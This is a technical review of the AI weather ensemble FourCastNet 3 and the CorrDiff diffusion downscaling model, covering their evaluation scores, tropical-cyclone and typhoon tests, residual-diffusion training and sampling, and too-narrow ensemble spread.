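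Between the second and eighth days of the forecast, the real weather falls outside the range of the ensemble more often than it should. Anyone using the model to estimate the chance of damaging wind or frost should first correct the probabilities against past forecasts.

### Sharpness, long runs and storm Dennis

A power spectrum measures how much variation a field contains at each length scale. It can show whether a forecast is blurred, with too little variation at fine scales, or noisy, with too much. After 15 days, the spectrum of a single FourCastNet 3 ensemble member, averaged over 2020, was still within about 20% of ERA5's at every scale. GraphCast, an earlier Google model that makes single forecasts, became steadily blurrier in the same tests.

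The developers also ran the model for 60 days, or 240 steps. Its spectrum still matched ERA5's down to wavelengths of about 63 km, the limit of ERA5's own detail. This is evidence that the model is stable, not that it is accurate. A map for day 60 can look plausible but bear no resemblance to the actual weather. To establish skill at that range, researchers would have to show that the forecasts beat the seasonal average, which spectra and sample maps cannot do.

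The paper's case study is storm Dennis, which struck Ireland and Britain in February 2020. Bonev and colleagues started the model at 00:00 UTC on 11 February. It produced a realistic storm, with winds that fitted the pressure field, and the storm differed between ensemble members. The start was 48 hours before landfall according to the text, but five days before according to a caption. The caption is closer, since Dennis arrived on 15 February. One success chosen by the developers is little evidence of how often the model misses a storm or predicts one that never forms.

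### Where the test flatters the model

Scoring against ERA5 gives FourCastNet 3 an advantage over IFS-ENS, because FourCastNet 3 was trained on ERA5 and its forecasts started from it. Gupta and colleagues scored IFS-ENS forecasts from 2022 against both ERA5 and ECMWF's own operational analysis. Against the operational analysis, IFS-ENS's one-day CRPS was 12% lower for 500 hPa geopotential and 27% lower for 2 m temperature. Those differences are as large as the one-day advantages in the table above. By day five, the difference was only 1% for geopotential, but still 10% for 2 m temperature. FourCastNet 3's lead in the first day or two is therefore doubtful, but its smaller lead later on is more secure, at least away from the surface.

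The starting states were also better than a forecaster could have had at the time. For 00:00 and 12:00 UTC, ERA5 uses observations made up to nine hours after the stated time, while ECMWF's operational analysis uses those made up to three hours after. GenCast also started from ERA5, so neither problem affects the comparison between the two AI models.

A good score on a grid also doesn't guarantee a good forecast at a weather station. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting (2026)* compared AIFS, ECMWF's AI ensemble, with IFS-ENS at stations. Before statistical correction, the overall CRPS of AIFS was 4.6% worse than that of IFS-ENS at one day and 3.7% worse at ten days. Gupta and colleagues checked six-hour FourCastNet 3 forecasts against instrument readings, but they were comparing two starting states and included no other model.

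The developers tested FourCastNet 3 on one year of weather and could not include rain because the model does not predict rain. Other groups have tested the model on additional years.

### Tropical cyclones

The most useful outside test is *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the French institute INRIA and the insurer AXA. They ran FourCastNet 3 and GenCast on 125 tropical cyclones from 2021 to 2023, all of which reached hurricane strength, and compared the results with archived IFS-ENS forecasts. Each forecast had 50 members, ran for 15 days and began about 12 hours before the first recorded wind measurement.

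A program searched every member for the storm. The researchers then turned the predicted positions into a smooth probability map and looked up the value where the storm actually was. An ensemble scores higher when many of its members are near the right place. Unlike the error of the average track, this method can handle members that split into two groups. The researchers scored only storms for which every model had at least ten members with an identifiable track at five or more lead times, which left 106 storms.

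| | GenCast | FourCastNet 3 | IFS-ENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position score (lower is better) | 13.31 | 13.39 | 13.49 |
| Storms on which the model ranked first | 48% | 29% | 23% |
| Members in which the program found the storm | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.4% |

FourCastNet 3 beat IFS-ENS on 58% of storms and lost to GenCast on 62%. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability density at the storm's true position, so a gap of 0.10 means FourCastNet 3 typically gave that position about 10% more density than IFS-ENS did. The gain is modest, and part of it may come from starting with ERA5.

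GenCast's CRPS was only about 1% better than FourCastNet 3's over the whole globe, but in this test it was 3–5% better around cyclones for most of the first nine days. FourCastNet 3 had a smaller average error in peak winds for roughly the first six days. However, that error was measured against ERA5, which makes cyclones too weak, so a forecast that matches ERA5 will still underestimate their peak winds.

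Record-breaking weather is a harder test, because the training data contain nothing as extreme. *Beyond the record (2026)* compares four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, with IFS-ENS on such events, but it does not include FourCastNet 3.

### Is the small-scale weather physically right?

A realistic power spectrum does not prove that the model moves energy between scales as the atmosphere does. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, using five-day, 50-member forecasts of the 500 hPa wind, all started on 26 June 2021.

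FourCastNet 3 had about the right amount of energy at each scale, but the models differed in how that energy changed over time. In IFS-ENS, the energy at scales below about 400 km fell over the five days, which Chen and colleagues interpret as the flow of energy towards larger scales that theory predicts. In GenCast and AIFS, energy built up at these small scales. In FourCastNet 3, it hovered around its starting value, with an artificial peak near 400 km.

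Chen and colleagues count this as a failure to pass energy upwards, whereas FourCastNet 3's developers regard a steady spectrum as one of its main achievements. The measurement cannot show which view is right, because energy can flow through a scale while the amount there stays constant, as water flows through a full pipe. Part of the fall in IFS-ENS may also come from the fading of small-scale noise in its starting states, which FourCastNet 3's single starting state lacks. The comparison uses only one start date, which is very little evidence.

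The study is more informative about the ensemble's spread. At scales of 4,000 km and above, FourCastNet 3's members started closer together than those of IFS-ENS, but their spread matched that of IFS-ENS within about 12 hours. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI models miss the rapid early growth of small-scale differences, known as the butterfly effect, but in their results only NeuralGCM clearly does so. At 400 km, the spread of both FourCastNet 3 and IFS-ENS had already levelled off by the first output, six hours into the forecast.

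### FourCastNet 3 against newer models

Gupta and colleagues made the only direct comparison of FourCastNet 3 with Atlas. They started both models from HealDA's AI-made analyses for 2022 and scored them against ERA5. IFS-ENS used its own, more accurate starting states. The values are CRPS.

| Variable | Lead time | FourCastNet 3 | Atlas | IFS-ENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopotential at 500 hPa (m²/s²) | 1 day | 36.0 | 35.7 | 23.9 |
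| | 5 days | 138 | 141 | 115 |
| Temperature at 850 hPa (K) | 1 day | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| | 5 days | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Temperature at 2 m (K) | 1 day | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| | 5 days | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

FourCastNet 3 is slightly ahead of Atlas on five of the six figures. But much of the error here comes from the starting state, which may hide differences between the forecast models. When forecasts started from ERA5, the best version of Atlas, which is slow, beat GenCast for about a week, and FourCastNet 3 did not. Kossaifi and colleagues found that the fast, single-pass Atlas was worse than GenCast for the first two days and better only around days eight to ten. Atlas is therefore not a clear improvement on FourCastNet 3 for a user who needs speed.

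WeatherNext 2 should outperform FourCastNet 3 by about 6.5%. It uses the FGN design, which beat GenCast by that margin, and FourCastNet 3 roughly ties with GenCast. Cyclone results also suggest that WeatherNext 2 is stronger. On 41 storms from 2025, Chalumeau and colleagues found that it located the storm better than IFS-ENS about 90% of the time and typically gave the true position about 2.5 times as much probability. It also beat a newer version of GenCast on 61% of storms. FourCastNet 3 was not tested in that round, which used different storms, so the size of its deficit is uncertain.

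Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) report in *WeatherNext 3* that Google's newer model has a CRPS about 5% better than WeatherNext 2's for the upper atmosphere, equivalent to about six extra hours of useful forecast. At stations left out of the training data, its error in 2 m temperature was up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's and 40% lower than that of IFS-ENS. The new model also forecasts rain and gives hourly surface fields on a 0.1° grid. In a six-week trial in summer 2026, it beat the second version of AIFS by roughly 10% in the first forecast week. Rasp and colleagues did not test FourCastNet 3, and none of these studies directly compares FourCastNet 3's CRPS with that of AIFS.

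These results also weaken the case for FourCastNet 3's elaborate design, at least for forecasts of up to two weeks. Rühling Cachay and colleagues matched GenCast on a 1.5° grid with an ordinary image-processing network that has no spherical filters. WeatherNext 2 was trained on scores at single points, without the spectral term in FourCastNet 3's loss, yet its cyclones combine strong winds with low pressure realistically. Chalumeau and colleagues measured a rank correlation of −0.83 between wind speed and pressure in these cyclones, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses.

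FourCastNet 3 was once attractive mainly for its speed. It came close to GenCast's accuracy at eight times the speed, by its developers' figures, and ran 60 times faster than IFS-ENS. That is still a reason to choose it over those two models, but not over WeatherNext 2, which also needs only one pass per six-hour step and whose code and trained weights Google now offers for download. Google also adjusted WeatherNext 2 to ECMWF's operational analyses, the kind of starting state that a live forecast uses, whereas FourCastNet 3 was trained only on ERA5.

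WeatherNext 2 is therefore the better first candidate for a new daily forecasting service, and a service that needs rain forecasts will need a model other than FourCastNet 3 in any case. FourCastNet 3 is still a reasonable choice for experiments that run for weeks and need fields that neither blur nor fill with noise, which is the property its developers have documented best. It also suits groups that want a large ensemble within Nvidia's software, or forecasts that start from HealDA, for which it has done at least as well as Atlas.

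## How does CorrDiff add local detail?

CorrDiff, short for corrective diffusion, adds regional detail to coarse fields like those from FourCastNet 3 and Atlas. *Residual Corrective Diffusion Modeling for Km-scale Atmospheric Downscaling* (Mardani, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version, which Nvidia developed with Taiwan's Central Weather Administration. A regression network first predicts the average of all the detailed maps that would fit the coarse input. A diffusion model then adds a random but realistic correction.

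### The task in Taiwan

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Source | ERA5 | Taiwan's regional physics-based model |
| Grid | 36 × 36 points, about 25 km apart | 448 × 448 points, 2 km apart |
| Near the ground | Temperature, eastward wind, northward wind | The same three |
| At 500 and 850 hPa | Temperature, geopotential, eastward wind, northward wind | None |
| Water | Total water vapour in the column of air | Highest radar reflectivity in the hour |
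| Number of variables | 12 | 4 |

The region is about 900 km on each side. For every number that CorrDiff receives, it has to produce about 52.

Radar reflectivity, the strength of the echo that rain returns to a radar, is used as a stand-in for rainfall. The echo grows with the sixth power of a drop's diameter, so one 2 mm drop reflects as much as 64 drops of 1 mm. Reflectivity is not among CorrDiff's inputs, and the only moisture input is the total amount of water vapour, so CorrDiff has to infer where rain is falling from that and the other fields. Mardani and colleagues deliberately kept the moisture information sparse to make the test hard. FourCastNet 3 forecasts all 12 of the inputs but has no rain signal, which CorrDiff can supply.

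The coarse and fine weather maps come from different models, which makes CorrDiff's task harder than enlarging a photograph, where the small image is usually a shrunken copy of the large one. Kim, Dean and Soma (2026), in *Mind the Residual Gap*, point out that such models differ in their numerical methods and data assimilation as well as in resolution. They may put the same typhoon in different places, and the coarse one usually makes it too wide and too weak. CorrDiff therefore has to move and correct features as well as sharpen them. Nvidia's current guide, *Generative Correction Diffusion Model (CorrDiff) for Km-scale Atmospheric Downscaling*, puts the largest reliable increase in resolution at 16-fold when the inputs and outputs are the same variables, and at 11-fold when the model must infer new ones. The Taiwan model infers one new variable, and its ratio of about 12.5 is slightly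 above the 11-fold limit.

The fine maps used in training come from a physics-based model that takes in radar readings, so CorrDiff learns to imitate that model, including its faults. The coarse maps are ERA5 reanalysis for the same hour, not forecasts, so the training doesn't teach CorrDiff to correct the errors in a five-day forecast, which are much larger than those in ERA5.

### Why a single diffusion model did poorly

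The developers first trained a diffusion model to generate the fine maps directly from the coarse fields. It learned slowly and produced poor maps with incoherent structures. This surprised them because the same approach works well for enlarging photographs.

The developers suspect that the coarse and fine fields are too different, above all for radar reflectivity. A direct model has to build everything from noise, including the large-scale pattern that the coarse input already mostly determines. The training noise must therefore be strong enough to hide even the most intense rain, and the model then needs many steps to remove it. In their experiments, both requirements made learning harder and the samples less realistic.

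A later comparison on the same Taiwan data supports part of this explanation. In *Stochastic Flow Matching for Resolving Small-Scale Physics*, Fotiadis, Brenowitz and colleagues (2024) tested CorrDiff against a direct diffusion model and against direct flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion that learns to transform noise into data along a straight path. The values are CRPS.

| Variable | CorrDiff | Direct diffusion | Direct flow matching |
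|---|---|---|---|
| Radar reflectivity (dBZ) | 1.89 | 2.39 | 1.88 |
| Temperature at 2 m (K) | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Eastward wind at 10 m (m/s) | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Northward wind at 10 m (m/s) | 0.95 | 1.06 | 0.90 |

Direct diffusion was worse than CorrDiff on every variable, and by 26% on radar reflectivity. But direct flow matching, which also starts from pure noise, matched CorrDiff on radar and beat it on wind, so splitting the task in two is not the only way to improve on direct diffusion. Splitting helps most with temperature, which depends largely on elevation.

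### Mean plus residual

Let y be the coarse input and x the fine map. CorrDiff writes the fine map as

x = E[x|y] + r

Here E[x|y] is the conditional mean, the average of all fine maps x that could go with the input y. The residual r is the difference between the actual fine map and that mean. Fluid dynamicists have long split turbulent flows into a mean and a fluctuation in the same way.

The split helps because the residual varies less than the full map. The law of total variance says that, at any grid point,

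var(x) = var(E[x|y]) + E[var(x|y)]

The first term on the right is the variation that the coarse input explains, such as the difference between a summer day and a winter day. The other is the average variation that remains once the coarse input is known. The variance of the residual follows in three steps:

- For a given y, the mean E[x|y] is a fixed number. Subtracting it leaves a residual that averages zero, so E[r|y] = 0.
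- Subtracting a fixed number does not change the variance, so var(r|y) = var(x|y).
- Applying the law of total variance to r gives var(r) = var(E[r|y]) + E[var(r|y)] = 0 + E[var(x|y)].

The residual's variance is thus smaller than var(x) by var(E[x|y]), the part that the mean explains. If the total variance is 10 and the mean explains 7, the diffusion model only has to learn a residual with variance 3. The standard deviation of what it must generate falls from √10 ≈ 3.2 to √3 ≈ 1.7.

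In Taiwan, the reduction is greatest at large scales. The regression network can learn how mountains cool the air and steer the wind, because these effects are much the same whenever the large-scale weather is the same. When a thunderstorm could form in either of two valleys, the diffusion model has to place it in one of them.

### What happens when the regression is wrong

The derivation assumes that the regression network has learned the true mean. If its prediction μ̂ is off by b, the method still works in principle, because μ̂ + (x − μ̂) equals x whatever μ̂ is. The diffusion model also receives the coarse input, so it can learn to correct a consistent error. It has more to learn, however, because the mean square of the residual becomes 3 + E[b²] in the example. The split would stop helping only if E[b²] exceeded 7.

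Overfitting in the regression network does more damage. If the network has partly memorised its training maps, its residuals on them are very small, and the diffusion model learns to generate corrections of that size. On new weather the regression makes larger errors, but the corrections stay small. If the residuals have a variance of 1 in training and 4 on new weather, the ensemble's spread is 1 and its error is 2, so its spread-skill ratio is 0.5.

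Kim and colleagues measured this gap with a two-step model that turned ERA5 winds into those of HRRR, the American weather agency's 3 km model. The mean squared residual was 0.55 on the training data and 4.29 on the test data. Under their formula, a diffusion model that reproduced the training residuals perfectly would have a spread-skill ratio of only √(0.55/4.29) ≈ 0.36, provided those residuals averaged zero for each input.

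CorrDiff's ensembles for Taiwan are also too narrow, with ratios of 0.36 to 0.43 in the test by Fotiadis and colleagues. The direct diffusion model did better, at 0.46 to 0.61, but was still well below 1, so the two-step design probably explains only part of the problem. Mardani and colleagues list other possible causes, including the choice of noise levels and the unusually large maps.

Both groups that studied the problem propose remedies. Kim and colleagues hold some data out of the regression network's training, compute the residuals on that data and use them to enlarge the residuals in the training set. This raised their mean square from 0.55 to 2.19, about half of what was needed to match the test data. Fotiadis and colleagues train the two parts together and add more noise when the regression performs poorly, which raised the ratios to between 0.44 and 0.61. Nvidia's guide still describes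 training the regression network first and the diffusion model afterwards.

### Training

Both CorrDiff networks are U-Nets with 80 million parameters. A U-Net shrinks a picture in stages, which brings distant features close enough together to combine, and then enlarges it. Shortcuts carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. Before the networks run, the program interpolates the coarse fields to 448 × 448 points so that they line up with the fine ones. It also adds four channels that encode position, so the networks can learn, for example, that a certain point is always colder than its neighbours.

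The developers trained the regression network to minimise the squared error. The guess with the smallest average squared error is the mean, so this pushes the network towards E[x|y]. They then fixed its weights and trained the diffusion model on 24,154 hourly maps from 2018 to 2020 by repeating these steps:

1. Take a coarse input y and its fine map x. Run the regression network to get μ̂ and compute the residual r = x − μ̂.
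2. Draw a noise level σ at random, so that ln σ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.2.
3. Add random noise n with standard deviation σ to every value of r.
4. Give the diffusion network D the noisy residual r + n, the noise level σ, the coarse input y and the regression's prediction μ̂. It returns an estimate of the clean residual.
5. Adjust the weights of D to reduce the loss ‖D(r + n; σ, y, μ̂) − r‖².

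Half of the noise levels drawn this way are below 1, and 95% lie between about 0.1 and 10. The developers scaled each weather variable to a standard deviation of 1, so noise with σ = 1 is about as strong as the variable's normal variation. Weak noise leaves most of the residual visible, and the network learns to restore its finest detail, while under strong noise it has to rely on y and μ̂. The developers chose fairly high noise levels so that the noise would hide even strong radar echoes.

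The diffusion network needs far more training than the regression network because it has to learn to work at every noise level. It processed 28 million samples, or more than 1,100 passes through the data, compared with 2 million samples for the regression network. (The paper calls these steps, but Nvidia's guide counts the length of training in samples.)

### Generating a map

To produce one detailed map, the original CorrDiff follows this procedure:

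1. Interpolate the coarse input to the fine grid and run the regression network once to get μ̂.
2. Fill four blank maps, one per output variable, with random noise of strength σ = 800.
3. Mix in a little fresh noise, then use the diffusion network to estimate the clean residual D. Compute the slope (r − D)/σ, which is the rate at which the current map r should change as the noise level falls.
4. Follow that slope to the next, lower noise level.
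5. Run the network again at the new level, compute the slope there, and repeat the move from step 4 with the average of the two slopes.
6. Return to step 3 until the noise is gone, 18 rounds in all. The last noise level before zero is 0.002.
7. Add μ̂ to the finished residual.

If r is 8 and σ is 4 at a grid point, and the network estimates a clean value of 2, the slope is (8 − 2)/4 = 1.5. Moving to σ = 2 changes r to 8 − 2 × 1.5 = 5. If the network now estimates a clean value of 1, the new slope is (5 − 1)/2 = 2. The average slope is 1.75, so the corrected value of r is 8 − 2 × 1.75 = 4.5. Averaging the two slopes makes this a second-order method. It follows a curved path more accurately than Euler's method, which uses only the slope at the start.

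Noise of strength 800 almost never occurs in training, where the typical level is 1. This probably does little harm, because when noise hides the residual completely, the best estimate is the residual's average given the input, which is close to zero if the regression predicts the mean accurately.

*China Regional 3km Downscaling Based on Residual Corrective Diffusion Model* (2025), which adapts CorrDiff to China, condenses the whole procedure into one formula. In the notation used here, it is

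sample = μ̂(y) + g(y, μ̂(y), ε)

where g is the complete denoising procedure and ε is the starting noise. All members of an ensemble can share the same μ̂.

The 18 rounds take 35 passes through the diffusion network, two for each round except the last, which needs no correction. In *Gen AI Super-Resolution Accelerates Weather Prediction with Scalable, Low-Compute Models*, Nvidia describes a simpler sampler with 12 Euler steps, which takes 12 passes. This sampler also leaves out the fresh noise of step 3, so the starting noise alone determines the result. Nvidia measured a speed-up of about 2.8 times, close to the 35-to-12 ratio of passes. It reports no loss of quality but gives no supporting scores.

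### Covering larger areas in patches

Nvidia's model for the contiguous United States produces maps of 1,056 × 1,792 points, more than nine times as many as the Taiwan model's maps have. According to Nvidia's *corrdiff* page, the US model turns 25 km forecasts into 3 km fields. Running a diffusion model on the entire map at once takes a lot of memory, particularly in training, so this version works on patches of 448 × 448 points.

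Nvidia calls the technique multi-diffusion, after a method that Bar-Tal and colleagues introduced for image generation in 2023. The regression network still processes the whole country. The diffusion model trains on individual patches of the residual, and to generate a map the program does the following at each noise level:

1. Cut the current noisy map into overlapping patches.
2. Run the diffusion network on each patch to estimate its clean residual.
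3. Put the estimates back in place. Where patches overlap, add up their estimates and divide by the number of patches covering that point.
4. Use the merged estimate to move the whole map to the next noise level.

The program has to merge the patches during denoising. If it merged them only once they were finished, one patch might have a storm in the overlap where its neighbour had clear sky, and averaging them would leave a storm at roughly half strength. Merging at every step gives both patches the same noisy values in the overlap before the next step, so they can develop the same storm while the picture is still vague.

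This works only if the patches are large enough. Two points further apart than the width of a patch never appear in the same patch, so the diffusion network cannot learn how their residuals vary together. Nvidia therefore advises users to make each patch at least as wide as the distance at which the autocorrelation of the residuals approaches zero. Autocorrelation measures how closely the residual at one point is related to the residual a certain distance away. It is 1 at distance zero and falls towards 0 as the points become unrelated. If residuals stayed related over 300 km, for instance, a 3 km grid would need patches of at least 100 × 100 points.

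The two-step method makes such patches practical. High-resolution weather maps are correlated over long distances because a cold front or typhoon affects the whole region. In the Taiwan data, Mardani and colleagues found that subtracting the mean removes these long-range correlations and leaves mostly local residuals. The regression network keeps the large-scale pattern consistent across the country, so each patch only needs to be wide enough to capture the residuals' local correlations.

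Patches save memory but slow the program down, because it works through them in groups instead of all at once. Nvidia's *Introducing the PhysicsNeMo Diffusion Module* (2026) reports that patches let the same GPUs handle maps with up to 64 times as many points.

A network trained on patches may also need to run on patches. *Climate downscaling with likelihood functional flow matching* (2026) includes a CorrDiff-style model whose two networks were both trained on 128 × 128 km squares. Applying the regression network to the entire region at once raised its average temperature error from 1.62 to 2.11 °C. The network normalises its internal values over the whole picture, and the entire region, which was 40% sea, had different statistics from the training squares.

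### One hour to the next

CorrDiff processes each hour separately. The regression part still changes smoothly from hour to hour because the coarse input does, but nothing links the random parts. A shower might appear over one valley at 14:00, vanish at 15:00 and reappear 20 km away at 16:00, even though each map looks realistic. Mardani and colleagues say they cannot guarantee consistency over time beyond what the coarse input provides.

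Changing the starting noise only partly solves this problem. *EnScale* (2025) tested CorrDiff on climate simulations, first with the original implementation, in which each ensemble member uses the same starting noise at all times. This links successive maps, but the members varied too little. Drawing new noise for every map made the variance more accurate but removed the link between successive maps. Repeating the noise also imitates weather only crudely, because the noise pattern stays fixed to the grid while real showers drift with the wind.

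Consistency matters most for totals over many hours. In the earlier example, the residual has a variance of 3. If 24 hourly residuals are independent, the variance of their total is 24 × 3 = 72, a standard deviation of about 8.5. If the same residual persists all day, the variance is 24² × 3 = 1,728, a standard deviation of about 42. Real weather lies between these two cases, so an ensemble with fresh noise every hour will underestimate the chance of a very wet day, even if its hourly values are perfect. Daily rainfall totals, such as those used for flood warnings, should therefore be checked separately.

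StormCast uses the same split into a mean and a residual but steps forward in time. Pathak, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Kilometer-Scale Convection Allowing Model Emulation using Generative Diffusion Modeling*, trained it to sample from

p(M(t+1) | M(t), S(t))

Here M is the detailed state of the atmosphere on a 3 km grid, S is the coarse large-scale state, and t counts hours. A regression network predicts the average state one hour ahead, and a diffusion model adds the residual. The program feeds the result back in as the next M(t), so a storm at 15:00 develops from the storm at 14:00. A global model supplies each new S(t).

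| | CorrDiff | StormCast |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Detailed weather at the time of the input | Detailed weather one hour after the input |
| Needs | Coarse fields | Coarse fields and the current detailed state |
| Detailed variables | 4 in the Taiwan model | 99 |
| Order of calculation | Any order, or all hours at once | One hour after another |

StormCast outputs 99 variables because each hour's output must contain enough information to predict the next hour. They include wind, temperature and humidity at 16 heights, which are closest together in the lowest part of the atmosphere, where storms draw in warm, moist air. CorrDiff doesn't use its maps as input for another prediction, so it needs to produce only the variables the user wants.

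Stepping forward can let errors build up, as they do in a global model, and it requires a detailed starting state. In its developers' tests, StormCast took that state from HRRR, whose data assimilation runs on a supercomputer. For light rain in spring 2024, the combined forecast from five StormCast members was more accurate than a single HRRR forecast for the first three to five hours. Combining members reduces error, so that comparison favours StormCast. Single StormCast members generally had larger errors than HRRR. StormCast's ensembles were also too narrow, like CorrDiff's.

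StormCast is better for following storms over the next few hours in a region that already has a detailed analysis. CorrDiff suits regions without one, if there is an archive of fine-scale maps to train it on. It can also add detail to any hour of a ten-day forecast without calculating the hours before it.

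## How accurate is CorrDiff?

CorrDiff adds realistic local detail, and in its developers' test it scored better than interpolation or regression alone. However, its ensembles are too narrow, and it recovers only part of a typhoon's strength. Most of the evidence comes from tests on reanalysis, and CorrDiff's errors grew considerably when researchers gave it real forecasts instead.

### The Taiwan test

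Mardani and colleagues trained CorrDiff on weather from 2018 to 2020 and tested it on 205 randomly chosen hours of 2021. For each hour they generated 32 samples from ERA5 data and compared them with the 2 km map from Taiwan's physics-based model. They also tested three simpler methods: interpolating ERA5 to the fine grid, a random forest (which averages the predictions of 100 decision trees and treats each grid point separately), and CorrDiff's regression network without the diffusion step.

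| | Radar reflectivity (dBZ) | Temperature at 2 m (K) | Eastward wind at 10 m (m/s) | Northward wind at 10 m (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrDiff, CRPS of 32 samples | 1.90 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| CorrDiff, error of the samples' average | 2.54 | 0.65 | 1.08 | 1.19 |
| Regression alone | 2.51 | 0.64 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| Random forest | 3.56 | 0.81 | 1.14 | 1.26 |
| Interpolated ERA5 | – | 0.97 | 1.17 | 1.27 |

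The first row is a CRPS. The others are mean absolute errors, which for a single forecast are the same thing.

CorrDiff's CRPS was 14–24% lower than the regression network's error, and lower at all 205 times. But the average of its samples was only about as accurate as the regression, slightly worse for radar and temperature and slightly better for wind. The design should produce this result, because averaging the samples mostly cancels their random detail.

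The lower CRPS therefore comes from the spread of the samples, and almost any sensible spread would lower it. If the regression's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a single forecast has a CRPS of 0.80σ. Scattering random values around that forecast with the right spread lowers the CRPS by 29%, to 0.56σ. With only 40% of the right spread, roughly what CorrDiff has in Taiwan, the reduction is still 21%. CorrDiff's actual reduction for wind was 22%. Adding plain noise to the regression's maps might have scored about as well, so the CRPS alone doesn't show that the added detail is realistic.

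The regression network improved most on interpolation for temperature, cutting the error by about a third, compared with only 5–6% for wind. A 25 km grid flattens Taiwan's mountains, so the network can make large temperature corrections that are the same every day.

Mardani and colleagues scored the maps again after averaging them over blocks roughly the size of an ERA5 grid cell, to reduce the penalty for placing a shower a few kilometres off. CorrDiff still had the lowest CRPS, but for temperature the average of its samples was now clearly worse than the regression, with an error of 0.59 K against 0.53 K.

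### What the diffusion step adds

The evidence for the diffusion step comes from power spectra and from how often each value occurs. The regression network's radar maps had too little variation at every length scale, and the diffusion step restored most of the missing variation. It also restored missing variation in wind at scales of 10–200 km and, to a lesser extent, in temperature at 10–50 km.

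The developers also compared how often each value occurred, and the benefit was again largest for radar. CorrDiff produced echoes of up to 43 dBZ, which indicates heavy rain, about as often as the target did, while the regression network and the random forest produced unrealistic distributions. Very hot and very cold values became only slightly more realistic, and the distribution of wind speeds hardly changed. CorrDiff's radar maps still had somewhat too little variation at scales above 100 km and too much at 10–50 km. Mardani and colleagues caution that 205 maps contain few of the rarest and most dangerous values.

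The diffusion step is therefore most useful for rain. A user who wants only the best single estimate of temperature can stop after the regression step, which runs one network once.

### Fronts

A model can score well on average over many maps and still get individual weather systems wrong. The developers therefore looked at cold fronts, where temperature, wind and rain should all change along the same line.

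In ERA5, the front that crossed the region on 13 February 2022 was a broad, smooth transition. CorrDiff made the temperature and wind change more steeply, both in the same place, and put the rain along that boundary. The front was still less sharp than in the target. The developers also examined other hours and a front from 2023. The amount of sharpening varied, but CorrDiff consistently kept the warm side of the front free of rain. It learned this from few examples. The developers estimate that fronts cross the region four to eight times a year and take about eight hours, so at most about 200 of the 24,154 training maps contained one.

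### Typhoons

Typhoons were rarer still, with 22 hourly training maps from five storms. They are also hard to recover because the ring of strongest wind is often less than 100 km from the centre, only a few ERA5 grid cells. For typhoon Haikui, at 00:00 UTC on 3 September 2023, the results were:

| | ERA5 | CorrDiff | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum axisymmetric wind (m/s) | 22 | 33 | 45 |
| Distance of that maximum from the centre (km) | 75 | 50 | 25 |
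| Strongest wind at any point (m/s) | about 27 | 40 | 50 |

The axisymmetric wind is the average wind speed around a circle centred on the storm. CorrDiff removed about half of ERA5's error in the typhoon's strength and size. The regression network made most of the correction to the storm's overall shape, and the diffusion step added the strongest local winds.

CorrDiff did much worse on typhoon Chanthu in 2021, which moved along Taiwan's coast 100–200 km offshore. In the target data, the strongest winds were about 25 km from the centre, so the storm was effectively over open sea. In ERA5 they were about 100 km from the centre, where Taiwan's mountains weakened the simulated storm, and at times it had less than a third of its proper intensity. CorrDiff improved on ERA5 at only one of the five times shown, after the typhoon had passed the island. Although CorrDiff can strengthen a storm that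 is too smooth in the coarse data, it can't reliably reconstruct one that is almost absent from it.

The developers then ran CorrDiff on 648 instances of typhoons in the region between 1980 and 2020, with winds of at least 30 m/s. They had no 2 km maps for most of these years, so they compared the results with the Japan Meteorological Agency's records of storm size and strength. For winds up to 50 m/s, CorrDiff removed most of ERA5's error. It also produced winds above 33 m/s, the hurricane threshold, five times as often as ERA5 did.

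CorrDiff shrank every storm, including those that were already the right size or too small in ERA5. It had probably learned from its 22 training maps that typhoons should always be smaller than they appear in ERA5. If a storm's radius is too small, the estimated strip of damage will be too narrow, even if the peak wind is right.

### Too little spread

In the Taiwan test, the samples were too close together for most variables, and the target value often lay outside the range of all 32. In a well-calibrated ensemble of that size, this should happen at only about 6% of points (2 in 33). The developers say that larger ensembles did not meaningfully change their findings.

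Fotiadis and colleagues measured spread-skill ratios of about 0.4 for CorrDiff's ensembles over Taiwan, meaning the spread among ensemble members was about 40% of the typical forecast error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time contains it only about half the time. A user who reads probabilities directly from such an ensemble will be far too confident.

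The ratio varies widely between applications:

| Application | Method | Spread-skill ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Stratospheric winds, north-eastern United States | CorrDiff | 0.32 |
| Weather in Taiwan | CorrDiff | 0.36–0.43 |
| Temperature in Europe, climate simulation | CorrDiff | 0.70 |
| Precipitation in Europe, climate simulation | CorrDiff | 0.90 |

The first row comes from Kim and colleagues, and the European results come from *Climate Downscaling with Stochastic Interpolants (CDSI)* by Larsson, Fuentes-Franco and colleagues (2026). The European model was trained on 58 years of data and the other two on three years or less. This fits the explanation that overfitting in the regression network narrows the ensemble. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove it.

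Other diffusion models can also produce narrow ensembles. *High-Resolution Climate Projections Using Diffusion-Based Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator* (2026) reports too little spread in both of its diffusion models. Generating a residual does not always make the problem worse. In *RainFlow* (2026), which estimates rainfall from infrared satellite images with a related generative method, a direct version and one that generates residuals had almost the same ratios, at 0.89 and 0.88.

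### Repairing the spread

Kim and colleagues tested their remedy, which enlarges the training residuals, on ERA5 and HRRR winds at five stratospheric levels. They trained on data from 2018 to 2020 and scored 12-member ensembles on 600 samples from 2021.

| Method | Root-mean-square error | Spread-skill ratio | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression alone | 1.85 | – | 1.54 |
| CorrDiff | 1.83 | 0.32 | 1.29 |
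| Direct diffusion | 1.86 | 0.64 | 1.19 |
| Remedy with the same type of regression network | 1.81 | 0.63 | 1.16 |
| Remedy with a stronger regression network | 1.72 | 0.72 | 1.10 |

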